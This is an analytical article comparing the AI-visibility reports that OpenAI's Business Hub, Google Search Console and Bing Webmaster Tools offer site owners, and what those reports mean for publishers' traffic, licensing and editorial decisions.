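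Server logs can supply the missing crawl data, but only OpenAI knows which pages are in its index. If ChatGPT never cites a magazine's new articles, the magazine can't tell whether OpenAI failed to index them or ChatGPT selected other sources. It therefore doesn't know whether to look for a technical fix or consider improving its articles.

Sterling calls Business Hub "a kind of GSC lite" (GSC is Google Search Console) and its data "pretty thin". His other comparison, to Google Business Profiles, the listings that businesses manage on Google, seems better. Search Console is organized around a website, so it naturally includes figures for each page, while Business Hub is organized around a business. That suits a plumber with a three-page site much better than a magazine with 10,000 articles.

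Gabe argued that good reporting would help the AI companies too, because more site owners would allow AI crawlers once they could see the benefit. Business Hub's totals might persuade a shop to allow them, but a publisher would probably want to know which articles ChatGPT uses before deciding.

### What Google reports

Google announced two reports on 3 June 2026 in *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console*. One covers AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with some search results, and AI Mode, Google's chat-style search. The other covers AI features in Discover, Google's mobile feed of articles. The Search report reached every site by 31 August, according to Sanchez's *Search Console AI Clicks* (2026). Small sites may still not see it. During the rollout, Google's John Mueller said the reports appear only "if there's sufficient data to display" (quoted in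 Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Console Generative AI Performance Report Expands To More*).

At first Google's reports counted only impressions. On 1 December Google added clicks and click-through rates to both reports, according to *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data* (Schwartz, 2026). Google may share more than OpenAI partly because of regulators. In June, Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* mentioned discussions with the UK's Competition and Markets Authority about giving site owners the right tools.

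Google explains its counting rules much more fully than OpenAI does. In its help page, *Generative AI performance report (Search)*, Google defines an impression as a user seeing a link to the site in an AI feature, so a name without a link doesn't count. If one AI Overview links to both Summit's leather-care guide and its size guide, the chart adds one impression for the site, but the table of pages adds one for each guide. If this happens 1,000 times and leads to 20 clicks, the click-through rate is 2% in the chart and 1% across the two pages, and both are correct.

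If a link appears only after the user does something, such as opening a list of sources, Google doesn't count an impression until then, as Mueller explained in Southern (2026), *Google's Mueller Explains How AI Search Impressions Get Counted*. Google also counts a follow-up question in AI Mode as a new query, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Console Now Counting AI Mode Clicks, Impressions & Positions*. A user who asks about boots, then sizes, then leather care could therefore give Summit three impressions in one conversation.

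The Search report can group its figures by page, country, device or date. It doesn't show individual queries, although Search Console does for ordinary searches. Google says too many AI queries are unique for it to publish them without breaking its privacy rules. OpenAI has much the same problem with prompts. Google instead sorts the queries into query groups, which are similar to Business Hub's topics.

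Google also added an impression share, which Sanchez says is reported in bands of 20 percentage points. If one band ran from 20% to 40%, Summit's share could rise from 21% to 39% without any visible change, then move up a band after gaining two more points. On 1 December, *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode* (Southern, 2026) described the query groups and impression share as still to come, so some owners may have received them later than the clicks.

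Owners can download the chart and table, but the table is limited to 1,000 rows. Missing values become zeros in the download, according to Google's help page, so owners can check the original to see whether a zero is real. Wilson-Beales (2026) reports in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here’s what I found* that the AI figures aren't available through Search Console's API. An agency with 50 clients would have to export each report by hand.

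### The dispute over Google's click-through rates

When Google announced the new click data, Schwartz reports, it said that half of the sites that appear in its AI features every day have a higher click-through rate there than in Search as a whole. The other half therefore have the same rate or a lower one. The claim doesn't include how much higher the rate is for the first half, so it is compatible with a large fall in clicks on the biggest sites.

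Steven Wilson-Beales, who writes a newsletter for publishers, found that the claim didn't hold for most of the websites he checked. On the typical site, AI features brought a "noticeable minority" of web clicks, usually at a lower click-through rate than the site's overall rate. Between the two periods he compared, AI impressions in Search rose on every site, while click-through rates fell on most. The gap was wider in Discover, where AI features supplied a large part of most publishers' visibility but a much smaller part of their clicks.

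Wilson-Beales says his sites aren't a fair sample of the web and doesn't claim that Google is wrong. He describes the differences without giving each site's click-through rates, so his analysis is better evidence of a pattern among publishers than of its size. A falling click-through rate also doesn't necessarily mean fewer readers. If impressions double from 10,000 to 20,000 and clicks rise from 100 to 150, the rate falls from 1% to 0.75% even though the site gets 50 more clicks.

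It is also unclear which links the publishers' clicks came from. An AI Overview can contain a Top Stories box, a row of news headlines that Google also shows in ordinary results. Google doesn't say in its help pages whether the AI report counts clicks on those headlines. If it does, a news site's high AI click-through rate may come more from those headlines than from citations in the summary.

Other early figures are mixed. *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR* (Southern, 2026) reports that ten sites had a combined click-through rate in AI features that was less than half their rate in web search. Barry Schwartz collected figures from ten sites for *Google AI Mode & AI Overview Click Through Rates Aren't All Bad* (Schwartz, 2026) and found rates from 0.09% to 4.74%. Together the sites had about 250,000 clicks from 165 million impressions, a rate of 0.15%.

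That average mostly describes one site, which had 92.8% of the impressions and 68.5% of the clicks. Its click-through rate works out to about 0.11%, compared with 0.66% for the other nine combined. Schwartz's own site had a higher rate in AI features (0.7%) than in search overall (0.4%). When he polled search marketers, slightly more reported a higher rate in the main report than in the AI report. This fits Google's claim fairly well.

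Clint Sanchez, whose agency works for small businesses, found higher rates in AI features on all five client sites he compared. The figures cover 5 September to 4 December 2026.

| Client | Click-through rate in AI features | Click-through rate in Google Search overall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vehicle title service | 2.8% | 1.45% |
| Trash can cleaning | 2.4% | 1.52% |
| Bail bonds | 1.8% | 1.05% |
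| Commercial cleaning | 1.6% | 0.41% |
| Portable storage | 1.2% | 0.25% |

Sanchez didn't choose the five sites at random. They are all service businesses with the same agency, and he included only sites with enough AI traffic to compare. Their results are therefore weaker evidence about sites in general than those of five random sites, which would all do better in AI features only about one time in 32 if half of all sites do. The low overall rates, especially for the last two, suggest that many of these companies' ordinary links appear far down Google's results, where almost any link in a summary would do better.

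The overall figures include the AI clicks, which makes the difference look smaller than it is. The vehicle title service's 1,710 clicks from 60,500 AI impressions were about half its Google clicks. Without the AI clicks and impressions, it would have about 1,710 clicks from 175,000 impressions, or 1%. This is approximate because Google may count only one impression in the total when the site appears in both an AI Overview and the ordinary results.

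None of these comparisons shows whether AI features reduce a site's traffic. Suppose Summit gets 200 clicks a month from 10,000 Google searches, and 2,000 of those searches bring 80 of the clicks. Google then adds an AI Overview that cites Summit to those 2,000 searches, and they now bring 60 clicks, all through the Overview. The other 8,000 searches still bring 120. Summit's figures would support Google's claim, because its AI click-through rate is 3%, well above its overall rate of 1.8%, even though it has lost a tenth of its clicks.

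### What Microsoft reports

Microsoft has reported AI citations in Bing Webmaster Tools since February 2026. Its AI Performance report covers Microsoft's Copilot assistant and partner services, and shows the pages they cite and the related queries, according to the marketing agency ROI Revolution. In June, Microsoft began adding citation share, topics, the intent behind queries, and a way to compare periods, as described in Southern (2026), *Bing Rolls Out AI Citation Share In Webmaster Tools*.

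The queries are grounding queries, the searches an AI system runs to find sources for its answer. Someone might tell Copilot about a knee operation and a walking holiday in Scotland, and Copilot might search for "waterproof boots ankle support". Summit would see the search but not what the person said about the operation. Reporting these queries is a sensible compromise between publishing prompts and publishing only broad themes. OpenAI could probably do something similar, since ChatGPT also writes its own searches, though it would still need to remove any that contained personal details.

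In October, Microsoft added Topics Portfolio, a beta feature that groups the queries by subject. *Topics Portfolio In Bing Webmaster Tools AI Performance Reports* (Schwartz, 2026) explains that the feature shows roughly how many citations all sites received for a topic, how many sites appeared and how many different queries the topic contains. It also lists the strongest queries for which other sites appear but the owner's doesn't. Only sites with enough data can use it.

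These totals help show whether a site appears more often because demand has grown or because its share has, which Business Hub doesn't reveal. Suppose Summit's citations for walking boots rise from 400 to 600. If the topic's total rises from 40,000 to 60,000, Summit still has 1%, and its new pages probably contributed little to the increase. If the total stays at 40,000, Summit's share has risen to 1.5%. The total is an imperfect measure of demand because it would also rise if Copilot put more citations in each answer.

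Page-level figures also make larger studies possible. Dodge's *What Bing's AI Actually Cites* (2026) examined 883,000 citations for 26 brands and found that support documents, PDFs and staff pages outranked blog posts. Summit should compare citations per page before it abandons its blog. A company with 500 support pages and 20 blog posts could get more citations for its support pages even if its average blog post was cited more often.

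The main weakness of Microsoft's report is that it had no click data when Schwartz wrote on 13 October. Summit might learn that Copilot cited its size guide 2,000 times, but not whether anyone opened it. Summit's own analytics can show some of these visits, but others may lose their labels, as some visits from ChatGPT do.

### The reports side by side

| | Business Hub | Google's AI reports | Microsoft's AI Performance |
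| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who can enroll | Eligible businesses that pass OpenAI's checks | Site owners with enough data | Site owners; Topics Portfolio needs enough data |
| Unit counted | Mentions, under an unclear rule | Impressions of links | Citations |
| Clicks | Yes | Yes | No, as of October 2026 |
| Queries or topics | Five discovery topics | Query groups | Grounding queries and topics |
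| Figures for each page | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rivals | No | Impression share, in bands | Citation share, topic totals and queries where only other sites appear |
| History | 7 or 28 days | About three months of clicks at launch | Reports began in February 2026; owners can compare periods |
| Export | Unclear | Manual download; no API for AI figures | Unclear for AI figures |

When Gabe wrote in July 2025, neither Perplexity nor Anthropic, which makes Claude, offered site owners any reporting. Forrester's 2026 comparison covers only Google, OpenAI and Microsoft. Owners who get many visits from Perplexity or Claude may want to check whether either company has since introduced a tool. Either way, they can count those visits in their own site analytics.

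### Why the rates don't belong in one ranking

Ranking the platforms by click-through rate could mislead marketers about how likely users are to click. The Business Hub dashboard with 24 clicks and 690 mentions has a rate of 3.5%. A large publisher's top page got 3,800 clicks from 185,000 ChatGPT conversations in a month, or about 2%, according to an account of OpenAI's confidential report that Rijo cites. Schwartz's ten sites had a rate of 0.15% from Google's AI features. The two ChatGPT rates are about 23 and 13 times the Google rate.

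But the figures are for an unidentified business, a publisher's most successful page and a group dominated by one huge site. They also measure three different things, so the rates could differ widely even if the same people saw the same links on every platform.

Suppose 1,000 answers each contain three links to Summit's site behind a button. In 200 cases the user opens the list, and ten users click a link. Under Google's rule, Summit has 200 impressions and a click-through rate of 5%. For the same ten clicks, a platform that counted every answer would report 1%, and one that counted every link, hidden or not, would report 0.3%.

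Total clicks are safer to compare, as long as the dates match. If Summit gets 24 clicks from ChatGPT and 300 from Google's AI features in the same 28 days, Google's features are the larger source of visitors, whatever the rates. Summit's Search total already includes those 300 clicks, so adding them would count them twice. Google's help pages don't make clear whether Discover's main totals also include the AI figures, so Wilson-Beales advises against adding or subtracting them.

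Comparing trends across platforms can also help explain a drop. If Summit's ChatGPT mentions, Google AI impressions and Bing citations all fall by about 30% in January, the likely cause is weaker demand or a fault on Summit's site. If only the ChatGPT mentions fall, the cause is probably specific to ChatGPT.

Summit should start with Google's or Microsoft's report when it has a question about a particular page. Microsoft's is also the best place to look for subjects on which rivals appear and Summit doesn't. Summit can use these reports to decide what to test in ChatGPT, but it still needs to run the test. Chen and Koudas found that ChatGPT mostly retrieves pages that don't rank well on Google, so a guide that does well in AI Overviews may never appear in ChatGPT. Of the three, only Business Hub shows how many people clicked through from ChatGPT.

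## What publishers gain and what they still lack

Publishers that claim their business get OpenAI's own figures for their site but don't learn which articles ChatGPT used. The reports can therefore help with decisions about the whole site, but much less with decisions about what to write, update or sell. Some news organizations may not be able to claim their business.

### The case for a publishers' Search Console

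Before November, OpenAI gave figures on its unpaid answers only to a small group of publishers. Now any publisher that passes the checks can get some for free. News organizations may learn more from them than most businesses. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI is now a decision layer for customers’* that Semrush found ChatGPT cites news more than Gemini or Google's AI tools do.

The most obvious use of Business Hub is planning. Crowe reported that ChatGPT's citations of major publishers fell by as much as 90%. A publisher's own analytics could show only that fewer readers were arriving. With Business Hub, the publisher can also see whether mentions fell, which would suggest that ChatGPT was showing the site less often. This works only if OpenAI counts citations as mentions, which is uncertain.

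Publishers could also use the figures to sell advertising. The Daily Mail is running around a dozen GEO tests with brands and plans to make the service an official product next year, according to *The Daily Mail tests GEO with brands ahead of AI visibility product* (Davies, 2026). To sell such a service, a publisher has to convince brands that AI systems draw on its pages. Brands should find a total from OpenAI's own records more convincing than a vendor's ranking, since vendors' rankings often disagree.

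But a sponsor would want figures for the article it paid for. Suppose a magazine has 20,000 mentions in a month, and Summit, the bootmaker, sponsors one article in it. ChatGPT may have cited that article 500 times or never, and the magazine's total would look much the same. Summit could check its own Business Hub report instead. But if Semrush is right that a name alone doesn't count as a mention, the article could lead ChatGPT to recommend Summit by name hundreds of times without adding any mentions to either company's report.

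The third use is in licensing talks, where publishers negotiate payment for AI companies' use of their work. A publisher in talks with OpenAI can now cite a number that OpenAI produced and would find hard to dismiss. The number is less useful in talks with anyone else. In November, Yahoo became the first licensee of the Internet Licensing Collective, which offers publishers a new way to earn money from content used in AI search (Guaglione, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*), but a site that ChatGPT shows 20,000 times a month may be almost absent from Yahoo's answers.

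Pete Pachal, who writes about AI and the media, argues that publishers have considerable leverage because AI systems learn about brands from journalism. When ChatGPT recommends a boot, it may be relying on a magazine review by someone who walked 200 miles in it. This is plausible, but Business Hub gives the magazine little help in proving it. The magazine would need to know how many recommendations drew on its reviews, and the reports don't connect its pages to recommendations of other companies' products.

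### Why a tool for shops fits publishers badly

Business Hub suits retailers best, and the illustration on OpenAI's launch announcement reflects this, with a verification badge surrounded by shopping items and a storefront. Shopify has good reason to encourage its merchants to sign up. According to Rijo, the company told investors on 3 November that orders from AI searches had risen 3.3 times in a year, though it didn't disclose the starting figure.

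A shop mostly wants ChatGPT to recommend it, while a magazine wants ChatGPT to use its articles as sources, usually in answers that aren't about the magazine itself. Business Hub is better suited to recommendations, although citations are probably far more common for a magazine and matter more if it wants to be paid for its work.

Five topics are also too few for a general newspaper. Topics such as "boiler repair" and "blocked drains" might cover most of a plumber's business, but a newspaper covers politics, courts, football, recipes and house prices. A topic as broad as "local news" would give its editors nothing to act on, and five narrower topics would cover only a small part of what it publishes.

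The time periods are also a problem, because much of what a newspaper publishes is soon out of date. Suppose that over 28 days ChatGPT cites a train strike story 4,000 times, all within two days, and cites the paper's pension guide 100 times a day, or 2,800 times in all. An editor who could see both figures would know that the guide is worth updating and the strike story isn't. The combined total of 6,800 hides this difference, and a month later it will fall by more than half even if the guide still gets 100 citations a day.

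Publishers also have more at stake than shops when ChatGPT misuses a source. In 2024, the Tow Center, a journalism research center at Columbia University, found that ChatGPT misattributed and fabricated sources, including for publishers that had licensing deals. More than a third of UK adults hold a publisher responsible when an AI platform gets something wrong based on the publisher's content, according to research by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union cited in Digiday's *How Forbes is using ChatGPT referral data to create audience cohorts*. Business Hub shows a mention the same way whether ChatGPT summarized the article correctly or reversed its conclusion.

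### What OpenAI showed a few publishers

OpenAI has produced more useful figures before. In Search Engine Journal on 8 December 2025, Vincent Terrasi described one of its confidential reports for selected publishers. According to Rijo, a large publisher's top page appeared in 185,000 distinct conversations in one month and got 3,800 clicks, a click-through rate of about 2%.

The rate was lower when the count included repeat appearances in the same conversation. The publisher could quote the lower rate to complain about ChatGPT, and OpenAI could quote the higher one.

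The most valuable part for a publisher is that the figures are for a particular page. If each click came from a different conversation, about 181,000 conversations included the page without sending a reader to it. The publisher could study the article to work out why. Perhaps ChatGPT's summary told people everything they wanted to know, in which case a better headline wouldn't help. Figures like these would also be far more useful in a licensing negotiation than the 3,800 visits in the publisher's analytics, because they show how much ChatGPT used the article as well as how often readers opened it.

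The 2% figure is unlikely to hold for other publishers, because a page that people need to open, such as a form or a live results table, would attract many more clicks than one that answers a simple question.

Terrasi's account shows that OpenAI can count appearances and clicks for individual pages, so it probably chose to leave those figures out of Business Hub. OpenAI could apply its existing privacy thresholds to each page and publish the figures without exposing readers.

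It is unclear whether selected publishers still receive these reports now that Business Hub exists. A publisher with a licensing deal can ask its contact at OpenAI. One negotiating a deal could ask for monthly page figures in the contract. These might cost OpenAI less than a higher fee and would give the publisher better evidence when the deal is up for renewal.

### Who gained from the May jump in traffic

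ChatGPT's referrals rose 157% on 7 May 2026, and brands gained most, according to Pachal, who draws on a report from Similarweb, a company that estimates web traffic. The share of ChatGPT visits that went to brand homepages rose from roughly 25% to 60%. Recommended brands often got links in the text of the answer, but Pachal found that answers about the news had links at the bottom, where fewer people click.

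Other pages may still have gained. The table shows what happens to every 100 pre-change visits, assuming both of Similarweb's figures cover the same traffic.

| Where the visit lands | Before 7 May | After 7 May | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brand homepages | 25 | 154 | About six times as many |
| All other pages | 75 | 103 | +37% |
| Total | 100 | 257 | +157% |

The other pages' share fell from 75% to 40%, but their visits rose by about a third. Some of those visits went to shops, forums and government sites, so the figures don't show whether newsrooms gained or lost. A publisher can check whether it gained by using its own records to compare ChatGPT visits to its articles in April and June, leaving out its homepage because ChatGPT may treat a well-known newspaper as a brand and link to its front page.

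Pachal thinks OpenAI made links more prominent to support its advertising business. Profound, a GEO company, suggested that OpenAI uses clicks on the new links to help train a system for ranking ads. Pachal also points out that OpenAI began rolling out ads on the same day, but Rijo traces OpenAI's advertising business back to February, which weakens that evidence. If Profound is right, OpenAI would have little reason to make news links as prominent as commercial ones, because it would learn less about what to advertise from a click on an article about a war than from a click on a bootmaker's site.

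ChatGPT referrals to publishers have grown quickly, but from a low base. Chartbeat, which provides analytics to thousands of publishers' websites, found that page views from these referrals rose by more than 200% between December 2024 and December 2025. Yet chatbots still supplied less than 1% of publishers' page views, according to Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026). Over the same period, page views fell by 34% from Google Search and by 15% from Google Discover.

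Suppose a publisher had 300,000 monthly page views from Google Search in December 2024 and lost 34% of them, or 102,000. A year later it has a million page views in total, including 10,000 from ChatGPT, the top of Chartbeat's range. If ChatGPT page views tripled over the year, they rose by about 6,700. Adding the full May jump, a generous assumption for a newsroom, would bring them to about 25,700. That is 22,400 more than in December 2024, or less than a quarter of the page views lost from Google.

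### Whether a licensing deal brings more citations

A publisher might hope that a deal with OpenAI would increase its share of ChatGPT's citations. The main evidence comes from Press Ranger, a press release distributor, and OtterlyAI, which sells AI search monitoring. They matched 129.3 million citations from seven AI platforms against confirmed licensing agreements (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI-licensed publishers got 48% more ChatGPT citations in June, study finds*).

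In June 2026, news pages from publishers with OpenAI deals received an average of 10.2 ChatGPT citations, compared with 6.9 for pages from publishers without such deals. Publishers that had signed only with OpenAI received 112% more citations per page than unlicensed publishers.

OpenAI's partners are mostly prominent English-language news organizations, which ChatGPT might have cited more often even without the deals. The researchers tried to allow for size by dividing each group's citations by its number of cited pages. This stops a newspaper from scoring well just because it publishes a lot, but it doesn't adjust for reputation, subject or article quality.

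Dividing by cited pages also leaves out pages that ChatGPT never cited. Suppose one publisher has 1,020 citations spread over 100 pages, and another has 6,900 spread over 1,000. The first has the higher average, 10.2 against 6.9, but most publishers would rather be the second because it is cited almost seven times as often.

Some of the results hint at an effect specific to OpenAI. Google's partners had a slightly lower citation rate in AI Overviews than comparable unlicensed publishers, though they should have done well there if licensed publishers were simply more famous. Perplexity's partners were about even with unlicensed publishers on Perplexity. Publishers with OpenAI deals also got 57.9% of their AI citations from ChatGPT, a higher share than unlicensed publishers got. Thomas Peham, OtterlyAI's chief executive, concluded that a deal "tilts your citations toward ChatGPT." But OpenAI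 may have picked publishers whose work suits ChatGPT. Google and Perplexity may also have signed different kinds of publishers, and the researchers didn't publish how they chose the unlicensed publishers for comparison.

Article type could explain part of the gap. Best-of lists, buying guides and product reviews made up 46.9% of the citations to licensed publishers. If unlicensed publishers produce fewer buying guides, they could get fewer citations per page even if ChatGPT treated all guides equally.

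However, Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT's Search Index Serves Small Sites Too, Data Shows*, reports an analysis that found no difference in how OpenAI's own search index served licensed and unlicensed sites. Both findings could be correct. The index supplies pages that ChatGPT might use, and ChatGPT could still favor famous or licensed publishers when it chooses the few it cites.

Licensed publishers also seem to get more clicks. Press Gazette, a trade publication for journalists, analyzed data from TollBit, which helps websites charge AI companies for access. It found that publishers with OpenAI deals had roughly seven times the ChatGPT click-through rate of those without, Abu-Fadel notes. The gap is much bigger than the one in citations, but prominence could explain some of it too, because readers are more likely to click on a name they trust.

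A publisher that is about to sign a deal could produce better evidence than any of this by saving its weekly Business Hub figures for at least three months before the deal and three months after. If its mentions rise by 30% while its impressions in Google's AI features stay flat, the deal becomes a more likely explanation than growing interest in its work. One publisher's before-and-after comparison wouldn't be conclusive, but it would compare the publisher with itself. Several publishers that signed at different times could pool their figures to make it easier to rule out a general change in ChatGPT.

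### OpenAI's answer on clicks and control

OpenAI doesn't dispute that few people click. Varun Shetty, who handles its media partnerships, told a webinar held by the news publishers' association WAN-IFRA that people see answers as well as links, so the likelihood of a click "is naturally going to be lower". Shetty also saw "headroom" for improvement and said OpenAI wanted to give news a different design in ChatGPT from shopping or local search, according to WAN-IFRA (2026). That design could move news links out of the footnotes, or it could keep readers in ChatGPT for longer. Publishers will need good click data from before the change to tell which happened.

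Shetty has also told publishers that traffic is not the "core value" of appearing in ChatGPT search. Press Gazette reports that OpenAI hears from partners that the visitors it sends may stay longer or be more likely to subscribe. Charles Read, co-founder of the visitor-attractions site Blooloop, made a similar point about time spent on the site. These are anecdotes, but the idea makes sense because someone who has read a summary and still wants the article is probably more interested than someone who clicked on the first headline in a list.

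In the example above, the publisher lost 102,000 page views from Google and gained 22,400 from ChatGPT, so each new page view would need to be worth about four and a half times as much as each lost one to make up the difference. That is possible for a specialist site that sells expensive subscriptions. But a site that relies on display advertising earns roughly the same from an interested reader as from any other, unless the interested reader opens more pages.

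In the same webinar, Shetty emphasized that publishers have explicit control. A newspaper that wants readers but objects to unpaid training can use robots.txt to allow OpenAI's search crawler and block its training crawler. But there is an exception for pages that ChatGPT opens at a user's request, and the file can't stop ChatGPT from citing another site's rewrite of the newspaper's exclusive story. The newspaper would then lose both the link and the reader.

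Publishers could use this control to estimate some of the figures that Business Hub leaves out, because robots.txt rules can apply to a single section of a site. Suppose the magazine has a steady 20,000 mentions every 28 days, then blocks OpenAI's search crawler from its recipes. If mentions settle at 17,000, the recipes probably accounted for about 15% of the original total. The true share may be higher, because ChatGPT could have cited some of the magazine's other pages in place of the recipes.

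If mentions don't change but visits from ChatGPT to the recipes almost stop, OpenAI probably doesn't count citations as mentions. In that case, the magazine's mention count wouldn't show how often ChatGPT relies on its articles. The magazine would lose some readers during the test, so a small section is the best place to try it.

### Decisions publishers can make now

A publisher can already decide how much time and money to spend on ChatGPT. Suppose a magazine gets 500 clicks a month from ChatGPT and earns $20 in advertising for every 1,000 visits. Those clicks bring in $10 from advertising, plus $300 if one visitor in 100 buys a $60 subscription. A visibility tool that costs $500 a month would lose money even if it doubled the clicks, because the extra clicks would bring in only $310, unless the magazine also used the tool to win sponsors or a licensing deal.

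The same calculation helps a publisher decide whether to block OpenAI's search crawler. Abu-Fadel notes Cloudflare's argument that blocking crawlers can strengthen a publisher's position in licensing talks. Blocking the crawler would cost this magazine about $310 a month, plus the value of having readers see its name in answers. OpenAI would know that a publisher with 50,000 clicks a month had much more to lose.

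Wilson-Beales recommends using Google's new AI click data for similar purposes, including deciding whether to opt out and how much to pay for visibility tools. Publishers would benefit from looking at both OpenAI's and Google's figures before setting a budget, because a tool that isn't worth buying for ChatGPT alone may be worth buying for several platforms together.

A publisher can also tell advertisers how many mentions and clicks it received, as long as it gives the dates and doesn't call the mentions citations. It shouldn't promise that a sponsored article will raise the total.

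### Decisions that need figures for each article

Editors mostly need to know which articles ChatGPT uses. Forbes has tried to find out with outside tools. Nina Gould, its chief innovation officer, told a Digiday conference that Semrush and Similarweb show which prompts lead to Forbes articles and how much traffic follows. Forbes uses the data to group readers by interest, and found that visitors from AI platforms mainly want its lists and its coverage of wealth, entrepreneurs and investing, according to Digiday.

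Knowing this helps editors at Forbes decide which lists to keep current and what to offer a reader who has just finished one, even though AI platforms supply only a single-digit percentage of its referral traffic. But the prompts come from outside companies, so they may not be typical. Gould also reported that click-through on a panel of suggested articles rose by about 300% after Forbes based the suggestions on each user instead of the article. Those personal suggestions would probably have worked without any data from AI platforms.

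Publishers probably won't get the prompts from OpenAI, which says it isn't planning prompt-level reports even for ads (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads*). Advertisers also can't see the queries that OpenAI's system writes to match ads to conversations. Google and Microsoft already report AI visibility by page, so publishers could more realistically ask OpenAI for a citation count for each article.

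Such a count would help a publisher decide what to put behind a paywall. If ChatGPT cites a free guide 10,000 times but sends only 50 readers, the publisher gets little from keeping it open to the search crawler. A guide with 1,000 citations and 200 readers should probably stay free. The publisher's analytics would show only the reader numbers, which might lead it to close the first guide for lack of interest. With the citation counts, it could see that the guide is among its most widely used work and ask OpenAI to pay for it.

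Corrections are a more urgent case. Suppose a newspaper discovers that one of its articles gave the wrong dose of a children's medicine. It can fix the page within minutes, but ChatGPT may keep using an older copy. The newspaper can check its server log for new visits from OpenAI's crawler and ask ChatGPT about the dose a few dozen times, but it can't find out how many parents saw an answer based on the mistake, or whether any still do.
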